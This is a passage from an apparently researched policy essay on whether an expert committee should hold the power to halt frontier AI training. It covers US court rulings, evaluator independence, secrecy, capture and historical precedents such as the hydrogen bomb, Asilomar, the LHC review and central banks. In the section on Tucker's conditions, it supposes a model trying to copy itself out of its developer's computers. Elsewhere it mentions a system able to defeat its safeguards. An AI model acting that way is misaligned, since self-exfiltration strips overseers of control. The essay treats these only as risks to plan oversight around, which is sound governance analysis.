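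The Court reasoned that an agency uses executive power when it issues binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them on the government's behalf. A US committee on AI precautions would do at least the first two. If it ordered a company to stop training a model, the president could dismiss the members who voted for the halt and appoint others who would lift it. Members of a panel that only assessed risks might be safer from dismissal, since they would give no orders. But the Court left little of the old precedent in force and did not fully define executive power.

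On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court left in place Congress's protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Court based the exception on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI committee would lack. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

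Roberts defended the ruling by arguing that presidents must be able to dismiss the officials who use their power, because this keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Grant and Keohane would call this a principal–agent view, in which officials, like employees, ought to do what their employer wants. They contrast it with a trustee view, in which officials should use their own judgment within the limits of their office. Judges are trustees, so a judge who rules against the government that appointed her may be doing what her office requires.

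Both views have drawbacks. Under the principal–agent view, voters who dislike a decision about AI know which president to blame, but they can act on it only at an election, and a training run may last only a few months. Under the trustee view, the committee can resist a president who wants to win an AI race, but it can also resist one elected on a promise to restrain it.

Congress can still limit a president's control in some ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, before an agency acts. Suppose five of the committee's nine members belong to the president's party and six votes are needed to approve a training run. At least one member from outside the party would have to agree. The president could dismiss all four members outside the party, but if the law also required seven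 members to be present, the remaining five could not approve anything.

A minimum attendance rule for the committee protects the public only if training must stop when too few members remain for it to meet. If companies could train without permission, the president could disable the committee by dismissing enough members, and no one could order a halt.

A committee with worldwide authority would be outside the US government, so *Slaughter* would not directly apply to its members. But the committee's orders would probably reach an American company through a US agency, and the president could dismiss that agency's head for carrying them out.

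### How much US courts would defer to them

Even a committee whose members kept their jobs would have less power to interpret the laws it administers than it would have had a few years ago. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law it administered. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the law most likely means, although they may still find the agency's reasons persuasive.

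The dispute in *Loper Bright* was rather like the one over evaluators at AI companies. A federal agency had required the owners of herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their fishing, and the owners argued that the law did not allow this. The Court told the lower courts to work out the law's meaning without deferring to the agency, but did not itself decide whether the owners were right.

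Suppose Congress required "adequate safeguards" for any model that speeds up AI research, and the committee ruled that these included a 60-day wait. Before 2024, a judge who found the phrase ambiguous would have asked whether the committee's interpretation was reasonable. Now the judge would ask whether the law, properly read, lets the committee impose a wait. If Congress had clearly left that choice to the committee, the judge should respect that. The judge would still give considerable weight to the committee's factual finding that the model doubles the speed of research.

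Judicial review lets companies and citizens challenge the committee in court, but it moves part of the decision to judges, who are also unelected and know less about AI. Kornbluh thinks Congress should respond to both rulings by leaving less to interpretation. It could give an expert agency specific duties and firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. If the default rule barred anyone from using a new model for AI research until the agency had published its standards, a president could not help developers by stopping the agency's work. Kornbluh would also let citizens sue to enforce the rules.

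### Who would pay them, and who else does

Karpf criticizes Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, and one problem he raises is their pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thinks an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of that, would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators were paid as much as the company's staff, with money from its investors, they would depend on the people they were supposed to watch.

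Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects the arrangement at AI companies to work more like the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

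A law could partly solve this problem by funding the committee with public money or a compulsory levy on developers. Kornbluh suggests that an AI agency have its own source of funding. That would protect the members from a government that wanted to cut off their money, but it would also remove fiscal control, one of the few ways to hold a worldwide committee to account. The committee would also need enough money. The US testing center's budget of about $10 million a year would pay for 25 people at $400,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

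METR shows how hard it is for evaluators to be independent even when they take no fee. It is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR uses this for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

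METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic in public. According to Chan and Huamani, METR found that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Close ties evidently don't stop evaluators from publishing unwelcome findings, but outsiders can't know whether METR would have been harsher without them.

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI experts have no tie to a frontier developer. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology firms, a wider group than frontier developers. The people who know most about training frontier models are likely to have even closer ties, because they learned by doing it at a frontier developer. Some philosophers also have ties, as employees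 of Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Shares are a bigger problem than old salaries. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's stock market listing, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, made hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each. A committee member who kept $100 million in Anthropic shares would lose $10 million by voting for a halt that cut the company's value by 10%, and might gain nearly as much by voting to halt a competitor. A member can sell the shares, but friendships and hopes of a future job are harder to get rid of. People can also have an interest in finding danger. A safety researcher whose donors fear AI might lose their support by concluding that most models are harmless.

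The committee could exclude everyone with ties to AI companies, but the remaining members might not understand the evidence. A better rule would be stricter for voting members than for their advisers. An engineer who had left a company a year earlier could explain its training run to the committee, but could not vote on whether to stop it. The rule could also make members wait several years before working for a company they had ruled on. The committee would still depend on information from people with a stake in its decisions, so it would need staff who could repeat the important tests.

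### What the committee could publish

Outsiders can judge an expert body's decisions only if they know what it knew. Some of that information could help somebody make a weapon or let a competitor copy years of research. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't release everything, and it offers evaluators deep access as a substitute. The public would then rely on the evaluators' conclusions instead of the evidence.

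Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information. After Anthropic's redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

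They still can't judge how strong it was. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. An outside expert might have interpreted it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the limits on computing power or data that might slow the acceleration. Whether the company in the example should stop training could depend on that analysis, because a halt is less urgent if a shortage of chips will soon slow the research anyway.

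Evaluators with access to secret evidence can catch a misleading public account. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment, but wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. A legislature with subpoena power could check the expert body's evidence without publishing it.

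The US government has kept secret its framework for reviewing AI models before release, which it finished around 1 August 2026. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy sued, and the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

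On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists among them a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". To withhold it, the government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal or privileged communications.

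The government may have a good reason to hide parts of the framework, such as details of how it tests for weapons knowledge. But secret rules damage accountability more than secret evidence does, because nobody outside the government can tell whether it followed the rules or favored one company over another. If only the evidence is secret, people can still ask whether a trustworthy evaluator thought the company had met the standard. Allen writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration is choosing which companies can release their products, and that Congress, the public and outside experts have no oversight of those choices.

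A committee could keep dangerous details secret and still publish a great deal. For the research model, it could publish the threshold before training began, and then its estimate of the speed-up, each member's vote and any dissenters' reasons. A few legislators and a second team of evaluators could see the training methods and internal data. The committee could release some of that evidence a few years later, when competitors could no longer learn from it. Questions that test whether a model can help make a biological weapon might have to stay secret permanently, but the committee could still report whether the model had passed.

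### Capture and seizure

Even regulators without shares or secrets can come to serve the companies they oversee. They talk to those companies far more often than to the public, rely on them for information, and may start to see problems as the companies do. Kornbluh thinks this kind of capture was already weakening US expert agencies before the Supreme Court's rulings.

Regulatory capture is more likely in AI because so much money is at stake. If a halt lowered the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 1%, its shareholders would lose $15 billion, or 1,500 times the annual budget of the US testing center. The company could spend a large part of that on lawyers, research that supports its position, and jobs for former officials. With nine members deciding for the whole world, it would need to win over only five people.

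A government or political faction might also seize the committee. Whoever controlled it could stop every rival's training run and let one favored project continue. They would also be able to see what their rivals were doing, by using the committee's power to inspect data centers everywhere. If superintelligence can do what its developers expect, being the only one allowed to build it could bring lasting power over everyone else.

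The danger that somebody takes control of the committee grows the longer it exists. If the chance were 2% in any one year (an invented figure), it would be about 10% over five years and about 45% over thirty. Even a small annual risk becomes large for a permanent institution, which is a reason to set up the committee for only a few years at a time and require states to vote on renewing it.

Supporters of strict controls reply that governments already have comparable powers. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that governments have banned chemical weapons and signed nuclear arms treaties without the world becoming totalitarian. Stopping work on superintelligence would add little to what states already regulate. It would not need to intrude on ordinary people, because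 training a leading model takes vast quantities of specialized chips and electricity.

This is a good answer to the claim that any restriction on AI leads to tyranny. The US government already has such power over AI, as it showed when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. Allen fears that the present administration will use its control over releases to reward and punish companies. A committee with published rules might be an improvement on that.

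But the powers in these examples belong to many governments, each of which can resist the others. If one government misuses its control over chemicals, the rest still have theirs. If a single committee misused its power, there would be no other authority to turn to. The treaty that the supplement supports would also forbid governments to build superintelligence. A committee that can grant permission is a more tempting target than a flat ban, because whoever seized the committee could grant themselves permission.

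The supplement also accepts that people might be able to do significant AI development on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. It proposes stopping those improvements as well. If that failed, a committee enforcing its precautions would have to watch far more people than there are data centers, and it would be correspondingly more dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Tucker's conditions for delegating power

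In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out when a democracy may give a policy to officials whom politicians can't control from day to day. His model was the independent central bank. He thought independence could be legitimate where elected governments would be tempted to break their own promises, for example by cutting interest rates before an election.

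AI precautions have a similar problem. A government might sincerely promise to make every company wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, then drop the rule as soon as another country seemed to be catching up. An independent body would be less tempted to drop it. But Tucker's other conditions are harder to meet, and the number that the body meets depends on what it has to decide.

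| Tucker's condition | Enforcing a 60-day wait set by a legislature | Deciding how fast AI may advance |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can state the goal clearly enough to monitor it | Yes, if the law defines a new model and its use in research | No, because "safe enough" could mean almost anything |
| The public's preferences are reasonably stable | Perhaps, since most Americans want slower progress | Doubtful, since many people have not made up their minds |
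| Politicians would be tempted to abandon a settled policy | Yes, in a race with another country | Yes, once they had settled on one |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can assess them | Partly, since inspectors can check a wait but nobody knows how much risk it removes | No, since experts disagree about both the danger and the remedy |
| Officials would not make major choices about values or the distribution of power | Mostly, because the legislature has chosen the length of the wait | No, since they would weigh patients' lives against future people's and decide which companies could lead |
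| The legislature can oversee the officials and the policy as a whole | Yes within one country, if legislators can see the secret evidence | The same within one country, but no legislature could do it worldwide |

Tucker's conditions therefore give some support to an independent body that applies a limit set by others. They give much less support to a committee that chooses the limit itself, and they count strongly against one that chooses it for the whole world. Extreme danger, which his supporters could cite to justify an exception, doesn't make the committee's goal any clearer, and it makes the choices about values and power bigger.

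In the United States, *Slaughter* adds a problem that Tucker's conditions can't solve. Delegating the 60-day wait is meant to keep it in place when the president wants it dropped, but the president can probably now dismiss officials who refuse to drop it. Congress could write the wait into law, so that even a compliant agency couldn't waive it, and let courts enforce it.

Tucker also says the legislature should set the officials' purpose and the limits of their authority. The officials should decide by committee vote, publish the principles that guide their discretion, and explain their decisions well enough for others to judge them. For the research model, this would mean announcing beforehand how they would measure a speed-up and what they would do about a result near the threshold. A company could then plan for the decision, and a legislator could see whether the officials had changed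 the test after learning which company would fail it.

Finally, the law should settle in advance what happens in an emergency that the officials' powers may not clearly cover. Suppose the model tries to copy itself out of the company's computers during training, and no existing threshold covers this. If the law let the committee order a short halt, subject to a later vote by the legislature, it would also have to specify whether the halt continues if the legislature doesn't vote in time.

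## What earlier expert bodies did with dangerous or delegated powers

No committee has yet had the power to halt AI training, so the best evidence on how one might behave comes from older technologies. Governments and laboratories have asked experts whether to build hydrogen bombs, combine genes from different species, and run a particle collider that a few people thought might destroy the Earth. Governments have also let experts set interest rates, which gave them far more power than any of those scientists had.

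### The hydrogen bomb

In 1946 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear program, a General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The commission's five members made the decisions, but on technical matters they almost always followed the committee's advice, as McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

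In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice, and eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but all eight members opposed a crash program to build it, largely on moral and political grounds. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit never to build the bomb. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped that American restraint would set an example. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite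 other nations to join a pledge not to build it, and thought that outsiders could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge. All eight wanted the government to release enough information to explain its policy to the public.

Three of the five commissioners sided with the committee. But the commission told President Harry Truman that it could not settle the question itself, in a memorandum reproduced in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The heads of the armed forces complained that the scientists had no business giving strategic advice, according to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. They had a point, because physics couldn't show whether Stalin would follow an American example. Bundy found that Oppenheimer never gave a solid reason for thinking Stalin would.

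On 31 January 1950, three senior officials brought Truman the two-page recommendation he had asked for, and he approved it in a seven-minute meeting. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when everyone nodded, he said that the United States had no choice. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the public that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

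The public had no part in the decision on the hydrogen bomb, and hardly anyone outside the government knew about it until shortly before Truman decided. Even George Kennan, who advised the secretary of state on the subject, didn't know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb lobbied the president and the Pentagon, while the committee's members kept quiet because they had agreed to secrecy.

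Bundy thinks the secrecy helped hide a better option. Nobody could rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and American instruments had detected the Soviet test from outside the country. The two governments could therefore have agreed to ban large hydrogen bomb tests without letting in inspectors. Fermi and Rabi's proposal came close to this, but there is no record that anyone asked them to develop it, and nobody presented a test ban to Truman. Bundy doesn't claim Stalin would have accepted one.

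In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, who had run a nuclear weapons laboratory, worked out what might have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would still have tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it actually did. The United States would have begun its own crash program after a smaller Soviet test in 1953 and would have had a comparable bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. Its large stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. York thought it more likely, though, that the Soviet program would have taken longer, because there would have been no American test in 1952 to show that such a bomb was possible.

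York makes a good case that following the advice would not have been a military disaster, but it might not have restrained anyone. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks no president could have survived politically if the Soviets had taken the lead.

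The case shows that advice can achieve little when its recipient doesn't have to respond to it. A binding decision by the committee could have stopped the American program, but not the Soviet one. If the committee had decided by majority vote, the proposal that took the Soviet Union into account would have lost six to two.

In 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints testimony in which a lawyer made him admit that he had opposed the whole program, not just a crash effort. Later advisers could see that they might lose their own clearances if they gave unwelcome advice.

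### Gene research at Asilomar and in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, and most did.

Berg and four other scientists then organized a conference, held at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Most participants were scientists, though 16 journalists and four lawyers also attended. The conference had no legal power, but it became influential because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, largely based its June 1976 guidelines on the discussions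 there.

The scientists at Asilomar agreed that research should continue if laboratories matched their protections to the danger of each experiment. Under the NIH guidelines, these protections included four grades of laboratory, from P1 to P4, and weakened bacteria that would rarely survive outside the laboratory. The scientists thought some experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being. They also wanted the rules to be strict at first and to change as people learned more about the risks.

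These researchers restrained their own work before anyone had been hurt, which counts in favor of trusting experts. But they also had a reason to keep the public out. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg, who later wrote that they had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two public hearings on plans by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do recombinant DNA research in P3 laboratories there. In a recording used in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. The council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

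The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Some people urged him to appoint biologists, but he refused. In a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that scientists were divided over the danger, so it would be hard to find any who knew the subject and had not taken sides. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

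Sullivan chose nine residents, none of whom did recombinant DNA research. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists among them a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nun who worked with a hospital, and an infectious disease doctor. The panel could only advise the city's health commissioner, but it could ask the universities for reports and laboratory plans, and hire consultants if Sullivan agreed.

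In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. On 7 February the council voted 9 to 0 to make these recommendations law in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977).

| | NIH guidelines, largely based on Asilomar | Cambridge rules, based on the residents' report |
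|---|---|---|
| Whether research may continue | Yes, with protections that match the danger | Yes, with the same protections and some additions |
| Who must comply | Researchers with NIH money | Everyone doing such research in the city |
| Bacteria in P3 laboratories | Weakened strains for some experiments | Specially weakened strains for all experiments |
| Most dangerous experiments | Some banned, others allowed in P4 laboratories | Nothing that needs more protection than a P3 laboratory with specially weakened bacteria |
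| Oversight | A safety committee at each institution | The same, with a technician and a member of the community, plus a city committee |
| Laboratory workers | General safety rules | Compulsory training, checks for escaped bacteria in their bodies, and reports of unusual illnesses |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure |

The residents reached almost the same conclusion as the experts but were somewhat more cautious and paid more attention to the people who would be exposed first. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the board was praised by both Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed it. Meselson's only reservation was that requiring specially weakened bacteria in every P3 experiment went too far. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who led the board by then, replied that the rule added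 a precaution without causing researchers much trouble.

This is good evidence that ordinary people can make sensible rules for a technology without understanding it as well as its inventors do. But the residents had a lot of help. Scientists had already sorted the experiments by danger, and the stricter rule on bacteria came from a University of Michigan study. Sullivan had also chosen the members himself, so another panel might have been less careful.

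Participation caused some delay. About seven months passed between the first moratorium and the ordinance. The moratorium's final 30-day extension made no difference to Harvard, whose new laboratories weren't ready, but it delayed MIT, where some were ready.

Within a few years most biologists had concluded that their early fears were exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Cambridge became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, so its rules evidently didn't seriously hold back the field. But because the research turned out to be much safer than feared, nobody knows whether the scientists or the residents would have caught a serious danger.

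### The collider and the chance of a flawed analysis

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Before it started, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a lump of "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into strange matter. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, asked a group of physicists to review the danger. Four of the five who wrote the 2008 safety report worked at CERN.

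The reviewers who assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider only advised CERN, whose member governments could have stopped the project. They found no danger, and a committee of outside scientists agreed. People outside the member countries had no say, although the supposed risk extended to them too. Courts in the United States and Germany rejected attempts to stop the collider.

The physicists' main argument was that particles from space, called cosmic rays, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many of them far more energetic, without destroying the Moon or the stars. In a supporting paper, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano also argued that any tiny black holes should decay almost at once. If they didn't, those made by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth, which has survived them. If that was wrong too,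 any black hole that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see.

An earlier review shows how such work can go wrong. Around 1999, physicists assessed a smaller collider on Long Island, New York. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, recounts that on one set of assumptions they put the chance of a catastrophe below one in 5,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people on Earth, a one-in-5,000 chance of killing everyone would mean an average of 1.2 million deaths.

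After the physicist Adrian Kent criticized the paper, a revised version changed the limit to one in 50,000. It also added that the paper did not attempt to decide what limit would be acceptable, a question that physics could not answer.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a more general problem. A calculation gives the chance of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The full chance of disaster is then:

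P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The report looks careful, so a reader thinks there is only a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), which makes the total risk about a thousand times the reported figure.

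In a talk, Mangano put the chance of a black hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If there were a one-in-100 chance that the calculation was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the total chance would be about one in 100 million. That total would be the same if Mangano had said 10⁻²⁰, so making the calculation more precise would not help.

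Serious scientists make such mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals. One analysis of the Long Island collider took about 30 steps to show that the risk was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

That collider had also been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument about cosmic rays. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had escaped would be alive, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this flaw, which the experts had missed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

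Ord and colleagues admit that their formula depends on a number that is very hard to estimate, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A defender of the physicists can object that this chance may be low, since most flawed safety arguments are about things that are safe anyway. Ord and colleagues show how low it would have to be. If people would accept at most 1,000 deaths on average from running the collider, and there was a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought the physicists needed to argue that it was that low.

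Another objection is that the formula seems to forbid everything, since nobody can completely prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can describe how dropping it might do so, and so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous. By contrast, people had proposed ways the collider could cause harm.

The practical remedy is to support the same conclusion with separate arguments. If two arguments each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised the black hole analysis for combining arguments this way. They also recommended bringing in people from outside physics and having one team assess the risk while another argued that the danger was real.

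The collider has run at high energies since 2010 without disaster. That is only limited reassurance, because the Earth would have had a 99.9% chance of surviving even if the risk had been one in 1,000.

For AI, the formula matters most when a developer claims that a model is almost certainly safe. Suppose a company estimates a one-in-a-million chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. If the company's argument has a one-in-20 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would then be one in 100, the overall chance is about one in 2,000. An expert who already puts the risk at 5% would have much less reason to adjust the estimate.

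### Central banks

Central banks are the usual example of experts who have power and use it well. A small committee, mostly economists and bankers appointed by elected politicians, sets interest rates for a whole country. Voters and legislators have no vote on those decisions, though a legislature can usually change the bank's goal or its powers. The aim is to remove the temptation Paul Tucker described to cut rates too far before an election, which leads to higher inflation later.

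Early evidence suggested that central bank independence lowered inflation without harming growth or employment. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and less stable inflation. They found little sign that political control affected growth or unemployment.

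Many governments made their central banks more independent. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* reports that none of 72 countries had a strongly independent central bank in the 1980s, and that 28 of 96 did by 2003.

Economists have since questioned whether independence was the cause. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s, for example, and might have punished any government that let prices soar, whoever set interest rates. In that case, public opinion would have produced both the independent bank and the low inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports a similar criticism, that the studies found only the immediate cause of low inflation, not the ultimate one. Critics also doubted whether researchers could turn features of a law into a score, and objected to mixing periods of fixed and floating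 exchange rates, because central banks perform very differently under each.

A law may also be a poor guide to who really decides. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti pointed out in 1992 that a central bank's actual independence also depends on factors such as its informal arrangements with the government and the quality of its research department. They found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the rate at which governors were replaced was more informative. The St. Louis Fed, looking at a later period, concluded that independence better explained falling inflation in developing countries than in rich ones.

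Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) argued in *When Does Policy Reform Work* that results are mixed because reform does little where rulers can ignore the law or where other institutions already restrain them. It should help most in countries between those extremes. On that view, an independent AI committee would do little under governments that can ignore the law, which are the ones that most need restraining.

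The record of central banks gives some support to delegation, though less than their reputation suggests. Central banks also have an easier job than an AI committee would. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month. If a bank is supposed to keep inflation near 2% and it rises to 6%, everyone can see the failure, and the bank can raise rates. New Zealand's 1989 law allowed the government to dismiss the governor for failing to meet a published target.

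Central banks have done worse where success is harder to measure. Many were also supposed to keep the financial system stable, but no monthly figure measured how close it was to collapse, and most failed to foresee the crisis of 2008. Safety from superintelligence is more like financial stability than inflation, because a quiet year may mean that the precautions worked, that they weren't needed, or that a disaster is on its way.

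### What helped, and how superintelligence differs

None of these bodies chose its own goal and imposed its decisions on every country, as a single expert body on AI would. The experts with the most power, central bankers, usually work toward a goal that elected governments gave them. Four cases are too few to prove what makes such a body succeed, but some features seem to have helped:

- **Outsiders could check the work.** Kent found problems in the first collider review because its authors had published it. Secrecy kept almost everyone from examining the choice that Truman faced.
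- **The people in charge considered more than two options.** Cambridge could have banned the research or left it alone, but it allowed the work with extra conditions. Truman chose between racing ahead and falling behind.
- **Rules could change as evidence came in.** The NIH relaxed its guidelines when the danger proved smaller than expected, and central banks adjust interest rates several times a year.
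- **The rules covered everyone who could cause the harm.** Cambridge's ordinance applied to every laboratory in the city, whereas American restraint would not have bound the Soviet Union.

Superintelligence would make most of these harder to achieve.

| Technology | Could people learn from trials? | Could private companies make large profits? | Were rival states competing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes, from test explosions | Not mainly | Yes |
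| Recombinant DNA | Yes, from low-risk experiments | Later, but hardly any in 1975 | Only in secret |
| Large Hadron Collider | Partly, from natural collisions | No | No |
| Interest rates | Yes, from each change | Banks gain or lose, but do not set the rates | No |
| Superintelligence | Only from weaker systems | Yes | Yes |

In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The scientists were able to correct their model afterwards. Developers can learn from mistakes with weaker AI systems in much the same way, but they might not get the chance to correct a mistake with the first system able to defeat their safeguards.

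The biologists who paused their work in 1974 gave up some time and perhaps the credit for a discovery. Genentech, the first major company to build its business on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976. An AI company that paused today could lose billions of dollars to a competitor, and many of the people who best understand its models own shares in it.

Rival states could undo even a well-made rule. While biologists were agreeing on safety standards at Asilomar, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a program to use the new genetic techniques in biological weapons, and no guideline for civilian laboratories could stop it. Truman's question about the Russians would come up again if a committee ordered American companies to halt. The committee would need to show that China had stopped too, or that stopping alone was still safer, and it couldn't show either just by being right about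 the technology.

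## Arrangements that divide the decision between experts and the public

A single committee would have to understand the technology, decide how much risk people should bear, and get rival states to comply. Several proposals divide that work among different groups. They differ in who assesses the risk, who sets the standard, who decides whether a particular model meets it, and who enforces the decision.

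### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created on 26 August 2025, already works worldwide, but it only assesses AI. Its 40 members write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and shorter briefs on new developments. The annual reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and exclude military uses, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

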